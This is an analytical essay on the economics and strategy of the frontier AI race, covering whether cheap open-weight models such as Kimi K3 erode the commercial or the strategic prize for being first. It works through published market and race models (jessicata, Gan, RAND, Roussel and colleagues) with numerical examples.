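# Commercial and strategic prizes in the frontier AI race, and whether cheap open models remove them

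## The two prizes and what a cheap open model could remove

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These frontier developers are racing, meaning that each develops faster than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. They may want the money that a better model earns, the advantage of reaching some capability first even if nobody ever buys it, or both. The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so outsiders cannot easily tell which is at work. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to let anyone download it. This put more pressure on one motive than the other.

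### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it does. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it beat every other model the company had tested. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside firm that tests AI models, similarly ranked K3 third on its general index, about level with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests of front-end coding preferred K3 to every leading US model. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected in *Import AI 465* (2026) that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at some cost to its performance elsewhere.

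K3 was cheap compared with some models but not others. Artificial Analysis later found that it scored within three points of Fable at roughly a third of the cost per task, $0.94 against $2.75. But Sol cost only slightly more than K3, at $1.04, and the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $0.32.

Investors were alarmed anyway. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the Nasdaq fell 1.4% the day after the launch, in a sell-off that had already begun and that K3 made worse. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said K3 cast doubt on the prices US developers could charge, their valuations, and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The Axios headline was too strong. The blogger thezvi rejected it outright in *On Kimi K3* and guessed that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models.

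But a model six months behind can still take customers, because most corporate work does not need the best model available. Companies had begun moving to cheaper models before K3 appeared. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found Chinese models in the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. The delivery company DoorDash was already giving lower-level work to an earlier Kimi model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). By late August OpenAI and Google had cut prices and Anthropic had dropped a planned increase, although Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026) notes that OpenAI attributed its cut to lower running costs. In October Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which was priced a third lower than K3 and ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis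 index. Moonshot promised to release the model's weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

The damage from K3 may have been limited to the commercial prize. In tests by the British and American governments, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An intelligence agency would notice that gap, but a company that wants its invoices sorted would not. At the time, Anthropic let only a small group of enterprises use Mythos 5, the model on which it had based Fable, so the strongest American system was not competing with K3 for ordinary customers.

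### What Moonshot gave away

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also come with their code and training data. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's servers.

K3 is free to download but not to run. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that running the most capable version takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. The licence also requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before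 using K3 commercially. Seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day of the release, and Willison found that most charged the same price as Moonshot.

Moonshot has little compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train, study and run models, partly because of US export controls. It had to pause new subscriptions soon after the launch. The shortage helps to explain why Moonshot released its model openly. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* includes the argument that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence by letting others run its models.

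K3 also raised the question of how followers catch up so quickly. One method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and costs far less than working everything out from scratch. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this on an industrial scale. The Interconnects essay *Kimi K3* judges the contribution of distillation to be relatively small at most, while thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly played a part but clearly doesn't explain everything. Either way, Moonshot has some of the advantages of a fast follower, a developer that lets others pay for a breakthrough and then copies or builds on it. If distillation does matter, selling a model can help rivals catch up, because any paying customer could pass its outputs to a rival as training data. A developer that cared only about staying ahead would then have a reason to keep its best model off the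 market.

The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability that a closed model has reached. After K3, Interconnects put it at perhaps three to five months, somewhat less than thezvi's guess. A short lag leads to commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and prices fall towards the cost of supply. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes, but Thompson (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that one model's token is not worth the same as another's. K3 reportedly needs many more tokens than Sol to reach an answer, which can cancel the savings from its lower list price. Customers can swap one model's right answer for another's, so if both models produce it, the advantage goes to the supplier that can do so at lower cost, which need not be the one with the free weights.

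Wing VC's *Kimi* assumes that spending on running models will reach about $250 billion a year by 2030, with a gross margin of 80% for sellers of closed models and 45% for companies serving open ones. If all the work moved to open models, roughly $90 billion a year would pass from model developers to the owners of chips and servers. The assumptions are round numbers and a complete move to open models is unlikely, but the example explains why K3 was worse news for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Nvidia.

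### Two prizes, one of them in parts

The commercial prize is the revenue, market share and profit that come from selling a better model. It depends on customers being willing to pay more for that model than for the next best one, so a free model that is good enough can directly reduce it.

The strategic prize is the advantage of reaching a capability first, whether or not it is ever sold. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates it from the promise of profit and describes it as the hope of becoming the main arbiter of civilization's future. That is the most extreme form of the prize, and more modest forms need different leads to be worth anything.

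The most modest of these is automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems. Even a short lead in it has some value. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its follower when it builds a system that doubles the speed of its research. The follower downloads an equivalent system four months later. In those four months, the leader does eight months' work at the old pace and the follower does four. From then on both work at double speed and the lag is still four months, but it represents twice as much progress as before. This is one way to read thezvi's remark that K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, "but the months are denser now."

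Downloading the model does help the follower. Moonshot AI says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips, late in the model's development. K3 also wrote a compiler for graphics chips that matched or beat standard tools on the tests Moonshot ran, although Clark notes that the company did not describe using the compiler in training. So open weights can help followers do AI research as well as routine work such as sorting invoices. But the weights do not come with compute, so a laboratory with few chips can run only a few copies of the model.

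Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, so progress may speed up. Unlike the one-time doubling in the example, the speed-up in a loop would keep growing, so a constant lag in months would mean a widening gap in ability. The lead a developer needs then depends on how long each generation takes. If a generation takes a year, an open release after four months lets others catch up before the leader's next generation. If it takes three weeks, the leader will have gone through several generations before the public gets the first. Mateusz stresses that little is known about the conditions for such a loop or its limits.

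The most demanding version of the strategic prize is decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Being much more powerful than a rival is not enough. Mateusz gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed against far weaker opponents. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age tools and have repelled every attempt at contact. Nobody has had much reason to subdue them, as he partly acknowledges, so their case is weaker evidence than the wars. A lead in software would have to last long enough to be turned into weapons, industry or bargaining power, and rivals who saw this coming could react first. A much smaller lead might still give a state something short of domination, such as a stronger negotiating position.

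### Three hypotheses about the race

The sales hypothesis is that developers race because a better model earns more. When K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations that, according to Axios, depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. If sales are the motive, an open model that catches up within months removes much of the reason to spend so heavily on being first.

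On the arrival hypothesis, by contrast, developers race to get there first and sell to pay for it. mtslive's *Moonshot's Red Queen* observes that Anthropic gave up revenue by slowing the release of Mythos, which is hard to explain if sales were its only motive. But mtslive takes the delay as sincere caution, which is different from wanting to arrive first. Cheap open models would still slow a race to arrive first by reducing developers' funding, even if developers wanted to win as much as before. According to Interconnects, lower margins leave less profit to put into the next model, and investors who expect less from a company in the long run put in less money now. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for the frontier. The Interconnects essay agrees with him on the economics but doubts that the effect is strong enough to remove OpenAI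 and Anthropic from the ranks of the most valuable companies.

The third possibility, the single-prize hypothesis, is that the commercial and strategic prizes are in practice the same. Whoever automates research first would get better models sooner, stay ahead of the free ones, and spend the profits on compute for the next round. Commoditization would then intensify the race, because older models would earn almost nothing and companies could make money only from models better than the free ones.

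| When open models become cheap | Sales hypothesis | Arrival hypothesis | Single-prize hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Shrink, or move from frontier training to products and cheaper running | Hold up for as long as investors and customers supply the money | Grow, because faster research is the way out of commoditization |
| Prices | Fall wherever an open model is good enough | Follow the need for cash; thin margins are tolerable | Fall for matched models, stay high for the newest |
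| Use of the best models | On sale as soon as possible | In-house research comes first, even at the cost of sales | In-house research first, then sale before open models catch up |
| Government policy | Promotes exports and protects home companies' market share | Guards chips, model weights and research secrets, even if exports suffer | Does both, and treats market share as a source of strategic power |

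Some rows will separate the hypotheses better than others. Price cuts are weak evidence because all three hypotheses allow for them. Budgets look more promising but can also mislead. A developer that cares only about sales might spend more for a while to escape a cheaper rival, and one that cares only about arriving first would have to spend less if its investors left. The best evidence comes from cases where a developer has to choose between the two aims, such as when it could use the same chips to serve paying customers or to run experiments. Even then, the single-prize and arrival hypotheses are hard to tell apart, because a company that reserves chips for research may be doing so to increase next year's sales.

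Policy positions are just as hard to interpret. After K3, Washington considered action against Chinese open models, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei opposed a ban while admitting that it would shield his company from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that he asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models. His position is only weak evidence against a simple sales motive, because limits on chips and distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as its lead. In September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Lim and Wen, which fits every column of the table.

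## Market models: what an open rival does to the reward for a better model

A free model can take much of a company's revenue and still leave it with as much to gain from building a better one. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, shows this with a few lines of algebra and concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. A good free model therefore may not shrink the budgets for frontier research, as the sales hypothesis predicts it will.

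### One seller and one free rival

Suppose that n identical customers use AI for m days, and let f(c) be the daily value to each customer of a model that cost c to train. An open-weight model of cost x is free and gives each customer f(x) a day. One company sells a closed model of higher cost y, worth f(y). Customers already get f(x) for nothing, so the most they will pay is the difference, and over the whole period the company earns

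nm(f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model raises f(x), so the company earns less. Now suppose the company considers replacing y with a still more expensive model, z. Its extra revenue would be

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y)).

The open model lowers the prices of y and z by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gain from upgrading.

This stops being true once the open model overtakes y. Suppose that after k days the open model improves to x', which is better than y but worse than z. Without the upgrade, the company earns nothing from then on. With it, the company can still charge f(z) − f(x'). The upgrade is now worth

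nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x')),

which is less than before, because in the later period z competes with a free model that is better than y.

This example has one million customers and covers 360 days, with y worth $3 a day and z worth $4. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of training z.

| Daily value of the open model | Revenue if the company keeps y | Revenue if it upgrades to z | Value of the upgrade |
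|---|---|---|---|
| $1 throughout | 720 | 1,080 | 360 |
| $2 throughout | 360 | 720 | 360 |
| $1, rising to $3.50 after 180 days | 360 | 630 | 270 |
| $3.50 throughout | 0 | 180 | 180 |

If z costs $300 million to train, the company should build it only in the first two cases. In the second case, it has just as much reason to upgrade as before, even though it has lost half its revenue from y.

The third row is a problem for the single-prize hypothesis, which holds that commoditization intensifies the race because old models stop earning. In the second half of the period, only z can earn money, but it earns just $90 million more than y, compared with $180 million if the open model had not improved. Something else has to make the company race harder, such as a fall in the cost of training z, which jessicata lists among the factors the analysis leaves out. If the company could learn enough from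 the open model to build z for $250 million, the upgrade would be profitable again.

A company that has not yet built a model has no existing revenue to compare with, so every improvement in the open model weakens its incentive to train its first model. Good open models should therefore discourage newcomers before they discourage a company that is already ahead.

### Relaxing the assumptions

jessicata concedes that the assumption of a single closed seller is flawed. If two companies had equally good models and no running costs, each would undercut the other until the price approached zero, with or without an open model. The post's defence is that models have different strengths, so each company has something close to a monopoly in its own niche. Prices have not collapsed in the way simple undercutting would suggest. MIT Sloan describes high markups as almost inevitable with so few sellers,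 and Interconnects calls the closed laboratories an oligopoly.

Where niches overlap, though, another closed model may limit the price more than an open one does. If a competitor has a model worth $2.80 a day and cuts its price almost to zero, the company can charge only about 20 cents a day for y. An open model worth $1 or $2 then has no effect on the price. Competing closed sellers also have a motive to improve their models that a monopolist lacks. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, points out that companies may race over improvements of little value to customers because a small improvement can still shift market share.

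In 2024 jessicata set aside running costs as small relative to revenue, but they matter more with a model as large as Kimi K3. If running the open model costs each customer 50 cents a day, the company can charge 50 cents more for each of y and z, so this cost, like the open model's quality, doesn't affect the gain from upgrading. The closed models' own running costs do affect it. If z costs 60 cents a day more per customer to run than y, the $1 improvement is worth only 40 cents, or $144 million over the 360 days.

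The assumption that customers are identical leaves out the most. *The Task Frontier Race* sorts tasks by how many dependent steps they have and how well they tolerate mistakes. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time will finish 36% of the time. If software tests catch every mistake and the model gets one more try at each step, the success rates rise to 99.8% and 95%, and most customers would take the cheaper model. Coding is often like this, but medical dosing and control of payments are not, and the paper predicts that the best models will keep a higher price there. It offers no data, but its prediction fits the way companies have moved routine work to Chinese models.

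In the worked example, suppose the open model reaches $3.50 after 180 days only for 800,000 customers who can tolerate mistakes, and stays at $1 for the other 200,000. The upgrade is then worth $288 million instead of $270 million. The difference would be larger if the 200,000 also valued z more than everyone else, which seems likely for customers who can't tolerate errors.

### When the open model follows the leader

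jessicata's open model improves on its own schedule. If its developer learns from the leader, for example by distillation, then each improvement in the closed model eventually improves its free rival too.

*Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares an open model that improves independently with one that always reaches a fixed fraction of a closed model's performance. In the paper's game, a closed developer chooses the quality and price of its model, then a company that builds a product for end users decides whether to buy access or run the open model on its own hardware. When the open model improves independently, the closed developer may respond by improving its own model and cutting its price. Past a certain point, it can no longer keep its customer and make a profit, so it leaves the market. When the open model always reaches a fixed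 fraction of the closed model's performance, the closed developer never has to leave. But if that fraction is high, it may deliberately limit its model's quality, because improving the closed model would also improve the free one.

The leader's decision to hold back depends on an artificial assumption. A follower whose model is always worth a fixed fraction of the leader's makes no progress of its own, so it stops improving if the leader does. Moonshot would presumably carry on improving its models. But such a follower does affect the value of an upgrade, as an adaptation of jessicata's formula shows. Suppose the open model always ends up worth 80% of the closed one. It starts at $2.40 a day, against $3 for y, and rises to $3.20 some time after the company releases z. The upgrade is worth $72 million if the rise is immediate, $168 million if it takes 120 days, and $360 million if it never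 happens. So the lag matters a great deal to a company that cares only about sales, provided that the follower is copying. The dispute over how much K3 owes to distillation therefore bears on the race as well as on fairness.

Customers in this game can change supplier freely. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives them a reason to stay. A company that builds products on a model learns how to adapt it, and some of that knowledge is useless with any other model. If the learning is strong enough, the original seller charges little at first, while its customer builds up experience, and earns the money back later. If the experience carries over to a rival's model, the customer is harder to keep. The paper holds model quality fixed, so it does not directly address whether companies race to improve their models.

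Switching costs change jessicata's result, because they can protect the old product and also restore the full reward for a new one. Suppose that leaving the closed seller costs each customer the equivalent of 75 cents a day. When the open model rises to $3.50, the seller can still charge 25 cents for y, and it can charge $1.25 for z. The gap is $1 again, so the upgrade is worth $360 million rather than $270 million.

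All of this assumes that somebody will keep giving good models away. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) explains why a developer that is behind might do so. In its model, each developer wants to maximize its own position minus its best rival's. Publishing a model brings outside contributions and reputation, but it also helps competitors. Suppose a developer at 6 points faces a leader at 10, and publishing would add 1 point to its own position and 0.2 to the leader's. Publishing would shrink its deficit from 4 to 3.2, so it publishes. A leader has more to lose, because its rivals can learn more from its work. The model doesn't include money directly, but *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) reaches a compatible result from data on actual releases. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs,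 and infer that developers open their models for what they will learn from how other people use them.

An open developer that caught up might therefore stop being open. Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found that companies are less likely to publish a model the further it is ahead of its rivals. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, as Xu and colleagues note. A closed developer deciding whether to train z has to guess whether there will be another free model.

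### Companies that want more than revenue

The comments under *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* mostly challenge the assumption that developers maximize profit. One commenter imagines a lab that would rather not advance the frontier too fast but wants a better model than anyone can get for free. It might be content with model y while the open model is worth $1. Once the open model is worth $3.50, the lab has to build model z or fall behind, so the free release has sped up the lab's development.

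According to a reply, this requires the laboratory to care much more about being slightly ahead than about being further ahead. If its reluctance grew in proportion to its lead, that would have the same effect as lower revenue per customer, and jessicata's conclusion would still hold. The commenter accepted this and added that preferences may be inconsistent, especially in large organizations. A preference for a narrow lead doesn't seem far-fetched for a company that worries about AI risk and also needs customers.

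Another comment tells a similar story about two open developers. Alice has the best open model and would like AI progress to slow down, but she values the prestige of being best, or the market share it may bring later. When Bob publishes a better model, Alice releases her next one sooner. Jessicata's model cannot show one open developer speeding up another, because it has a single closed seller.

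A third objection is that founders are unusually confident that they will succeed, so they may take a long time to slow down after learning that models have become less profitable. Meanwhile, an open rival pushes them to stay ahead. Their confidence can easily outweigh the effect in the worked example. A founder who expects z to be worth $5 a day, when it will really be worth $4, will value the upgrade at $630 million instead of the true $270 million, even after allowing for the open model's rise to $3.50. But this confidence would only delay the effect, because founders need other people's money, and investors can lose confidence before founders do.

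### A prize for a wide enough gap

In the most serious challenge from the comments, one commenter thinks that open models probably weaken the profit motive but can strengthen a state's motive to race. In the commenter's example, China's government might believe it is too far behind to catch up and prepare in other ways for a rival's powerful AI. Then someone publishes a strong model, Chinese researchers learn from it, and spending heavily on AI looks worthwhile again. (Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so today the example would suit other lagging states better.) One objection is that a lagging company would get the same help. The reply is that open models make a company's training easier but its sales less profitable, and a government cares much less about sales.

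The commenter also suggests that a government's reward might have a different shape from a company's. A company earns a little more for every improvement over the free alternative, while a government might believe that the first country or coalition to gain a certain lead over everyone else wins, because it could then prevail in economic or military competition. If the reward does have such a threshold, jessicata's main result doesn't hold.

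Suppose the daily values in the worked example are capability scores, and a state wins a prize V if its best model is at least 2.5 points ahead of its rivals' best. Its current model scores 3, it could build one that scores 4, and its rivals have only an open model that scores 1. The upgrade would widen its lead from 2 points to 3, so the upgrade is worth V. If the open model improves to 2, the same upgrade gives a lead of only 2 points and is worth nothing. For the company, the equivalent change in the open model, from $1 to $2, did not affect the value of the upgrade.

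However, a better open model does not always discourage the leader. If V is large enough, the state may spend more than it had planned and aim for a model that scores 4.5. The commenter also allows that the threshold may be blurred, so that a wider lead only makes victory more likely. In that case, improvements are worth most in the range of leads where they raise the chance of victory fastest, and an open release could push a state towards that range or away from it.

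For a state that is behind, an open model can make it worthwhile to try to win, but it can also reduce what the state needs to spend to avoid losing. Suppose the leader's model scores 4 and winning the prize takes a 2.5-point lead, so the follower must reach 6.5. At $10 billion a point, getting there from 1 costs $55 billion. If the follower can learn enough from an open model to start from 3.5, the cost falls to $30 billion and a prize worth $40 billion becomes worth pursuing, which illustrates the commenter's argument. But a follower that only wants to stop the leader from getting 2.5 points ahead is safe once it can download the model that scores 3.5, so it could spend less.

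*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if rivals can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead will be short, so winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Publishing the weights would have the same effect. But a state close to the threshold has a strong reason to keep its best model secret, and the only open models available to its rivals would then be those that others had chosen to release. Easy copying also reduces the pressure to race only if the prize takes time to collect. If crossing the threshold settles the contest at once, a free copy four months later is too late to help the loser.

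## Race models and laboratory games in which arriving first wins

Whether a late free copy helps the loser of a race depends on what second place is worth. Most models of that value descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. How many it skips depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other, and what they know about each other's progress. Knowing too much about a rival can make disaster more likely by leading a team to skimp on safety.

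*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) points out that this model leaves out teams' reasons for investing in AI at all. More recent models include those reasons, so they can help show which changes in the prize would slow a race.

### Gan's model

The most detailed of these models has a prize that goes to one developer, with better odds for those who arrive earlier. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three developers from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any of the three wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each developer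 keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business.

Only differences in arrival dates affect who wins. If developer n arrives at date T<sub>n</sub> and developer m at date T<sub>m</sub>, the odds of n winning rather than m are

e^(κ(T<sub>m</sub> − T<sub>n</sub>)).

The parameter κ (kappa) measures how sensitive the contest is to a head start. The prize is a lottery if κ is zero, and the first to arrive almost always wins if κ is very large. At Gan's baseline value of 0.075 a month, being first helps a lot but is far from decisive. A six-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by e^0.45, or about 1.57. Against two rivals who are level with each other, its chance of winning is 1.57/(1.57 + 1 + 1), or 44%, compared with 33% if all three were level. A one-year lead raises the chance to 55%.

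Going slower has a benefit too, because safety research has more time to make each new model less dangerous. Gan measures this benefit by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. V, the value of a month, is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if all the developers take one month longer. When they are racing, they settle at the pace where

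V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%, so a reward is worth 0.25% less if it comes a month later. The prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, π, is one half in the baseline.

To understand the formula, suppose all three developers are level and one speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which raises its expected payoff by 2.5%. Getting everything a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. If it slowed down by a month instead, it would give up this gain and remove only a third as much hazard as if all three slowed down. It is therefore willing to slow down only if V is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

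If a common rule set the same pace for every developer, none would get ahead or fall behind, so the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry. The developers would then accept another month of delay whenever it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

| Gan's scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
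| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Developers can cut research to almost nothing and still finish in under six years because Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months whatever they do, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot of compute. Cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months.

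These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to produce that share. The contest for the prize therefore had to account for any speed that the other forces in the model could not explain, so the contest was bound to look important.

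The contest's apparent importance also depends on the order in which one removes the causes of racing. Replacing the contest with a lottery cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each developer already took full account of the danger it creates for the others, removing the contest would add only 39% of that improvement. Gan averages the two shares and gets 65%. The average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers race at the assumed pace.

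A developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If it cuts the share of its compute used for research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that sets no limit on speed.

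### What cheap models would change in Gan's race

Gan calls the prize commercial, but the developers' payoff in the model includes no revenue from customers, even though a developer racing at the baseline pace uses 45% of its compute to serve them. A developer wins the prize because of when it arrives, which makes the prize closer to a strategic one than to the commercial one that Kimi K3 threatened.

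An open-weight model that took half the developers' customers during the 18 months would therefore have no effect on the race. This result follows from what Gan left out, so it isn't evidence that real developers would ignore the loss. The developers in the model also never need to raise money, whereas real ones have to pay for chips.

Cheap models could still affect the race by changing what developers receive when it ends. But if they halved both the prize and the value of the business that each developer keeps, the developers would race exactly as fast as before, because π depends only on the size of the prize relative to the value of that business. This resembles jessicata's result, in which a free model can halve a company's revenue without reducing the reward for a better model.

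The outcome is different if cheap models reduce only the prize. Gan tried a prize equal to the value of each developer's business, instead of three times that value. The developers then spent 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 49%. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the period would last about 29 months. Halving κ has the same effect, because the race depends on κ and π only through their product. Gan suggests κ might be moderate in a market where customers can switch to a model that arrives later. Cheap open models might make switching more common and so reduce κ.

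Open models could also speed up the race by helping another developer reach the frontier. A fourth developer raises the required value of a month from 8.3% to 10.6%, and all four then spend as much as they can on capability research. If the prize also shrank to the value of one business, the figure would be only 5.5%, so the smaller prize would outweigh the extra rival. But open models may not add rivals at the frontier, since in jessicata's analysis they discourage newcomers.

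The effect of a fourth developer depends on how its hazard enters the model. In the baseline, four developers working at a given pace create no more total danger than three. Gan also tried giving each developer its own fixed amount of hazard. Developers may then spend less on capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

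### If every developer published everything

Gan considers a case in which every developer publishes all its findings about capabilities as soon as it makes them, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source. In this case, all the developers work from one shared frontier and arrive on the same day, so each has an equal chance of winning the prize however much research it does.

Sharing the frontier also leads developers to slow down until V = r, just as they would under a common rule. In the ordinary race, a developer gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard it creates for the industry. With a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward a little and increases the danger to everyone in the same proportion, so the benefit and the hazard are back in balance. With sharing, developers in the baseline use an average of 0.06% of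 their compute for capability research, compared with 0.33% if the prize were a lottery but everyone still kept their findings private.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late has a head start in the meantime. If rivals got a decisive finding four months late and arrived four months later as a result, the formula above would give the publisher a 40% chance of the prize instead of 33%.
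- **Private research.** Developers can keep some of their work out of the shared frontier, which gives them a reason to hurry again.
- **Foreign rivals.** The model has only domestic developers, but published findings also reach other countries. Publishing only to domestic developers would require some way of keeping foreign ones out.

Kimi K3 falls short on all three counts. It came late and from abroad, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond by publishing their own research. Weights are also not the same as findings, since downloading a model does not automatically teach someone how to train a better one. Gan's result therefore does not imply that K3 will slow the race among the leading American companies. They could all study K3 and remain just as far apart. The contest would disappear only if the leaders published too.

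### What second place is worth

In a race between states, the loser may get much less than a company that comes second in a market. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) represents this gap with a number, W, the winner's advantage. Two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0.

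Each state can pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model, and a catastrophe hurts both states. Both prefer to pause if the harm would be great enough, and both race if it would be small enough. In between, they may pause only if each trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the state behind it tries to overtake. Roussel and colleagues find that when W is smaller, so that losing is less bad, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of harm.

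W includes how hostile the states are, how much the loser benefits from the winner's AI, and how quickly the winner can turn its success into military power. An open model affects these differently. A state that downloaded its rival's superintelligence after a few months might get most of the medical and economic benefits, but the copy could come too late to undo a military advantage.

An open AI model might also make the race closer, which would increase the temptation to race. In Roussel and colleagues' analysis, two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners can then decide the winner. A free AI model that helps the trailing state catch up may therefore reduce what that state stands to lose and still make racing more attractive to both. They don't model copying, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

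The effect of making second place more valuable is easier to see in the RAND model. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all of the mental work that humans do. The first to develop it receives A, and the other, which can only adopt the technology later, receives B. Each country can develop at a normal pace or accelerate. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of disaster. If both choose the same pace, each has a one-half chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is less than one half.

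Against a rival at the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is therefore worth accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated.

Suppose first place is worth 100, accelerating reduces a country's payoff by 10, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of winning. The table compares a race in which second place is worth 20 with one in which it is worth 60 because the loser gets a free copy of the winner's system.

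| | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 80 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 78 for that country, 62 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 70 each |

When second place is worth 20, a country whose rival goes at the normal pace gains 6 by accelerating. When it is worth 60, the country loses 2. This makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each country expects the other to accelerate, both will still accelerate, because doing so is worth 70 and keeping to the normal pace is worth 62. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for countries to check on each other.

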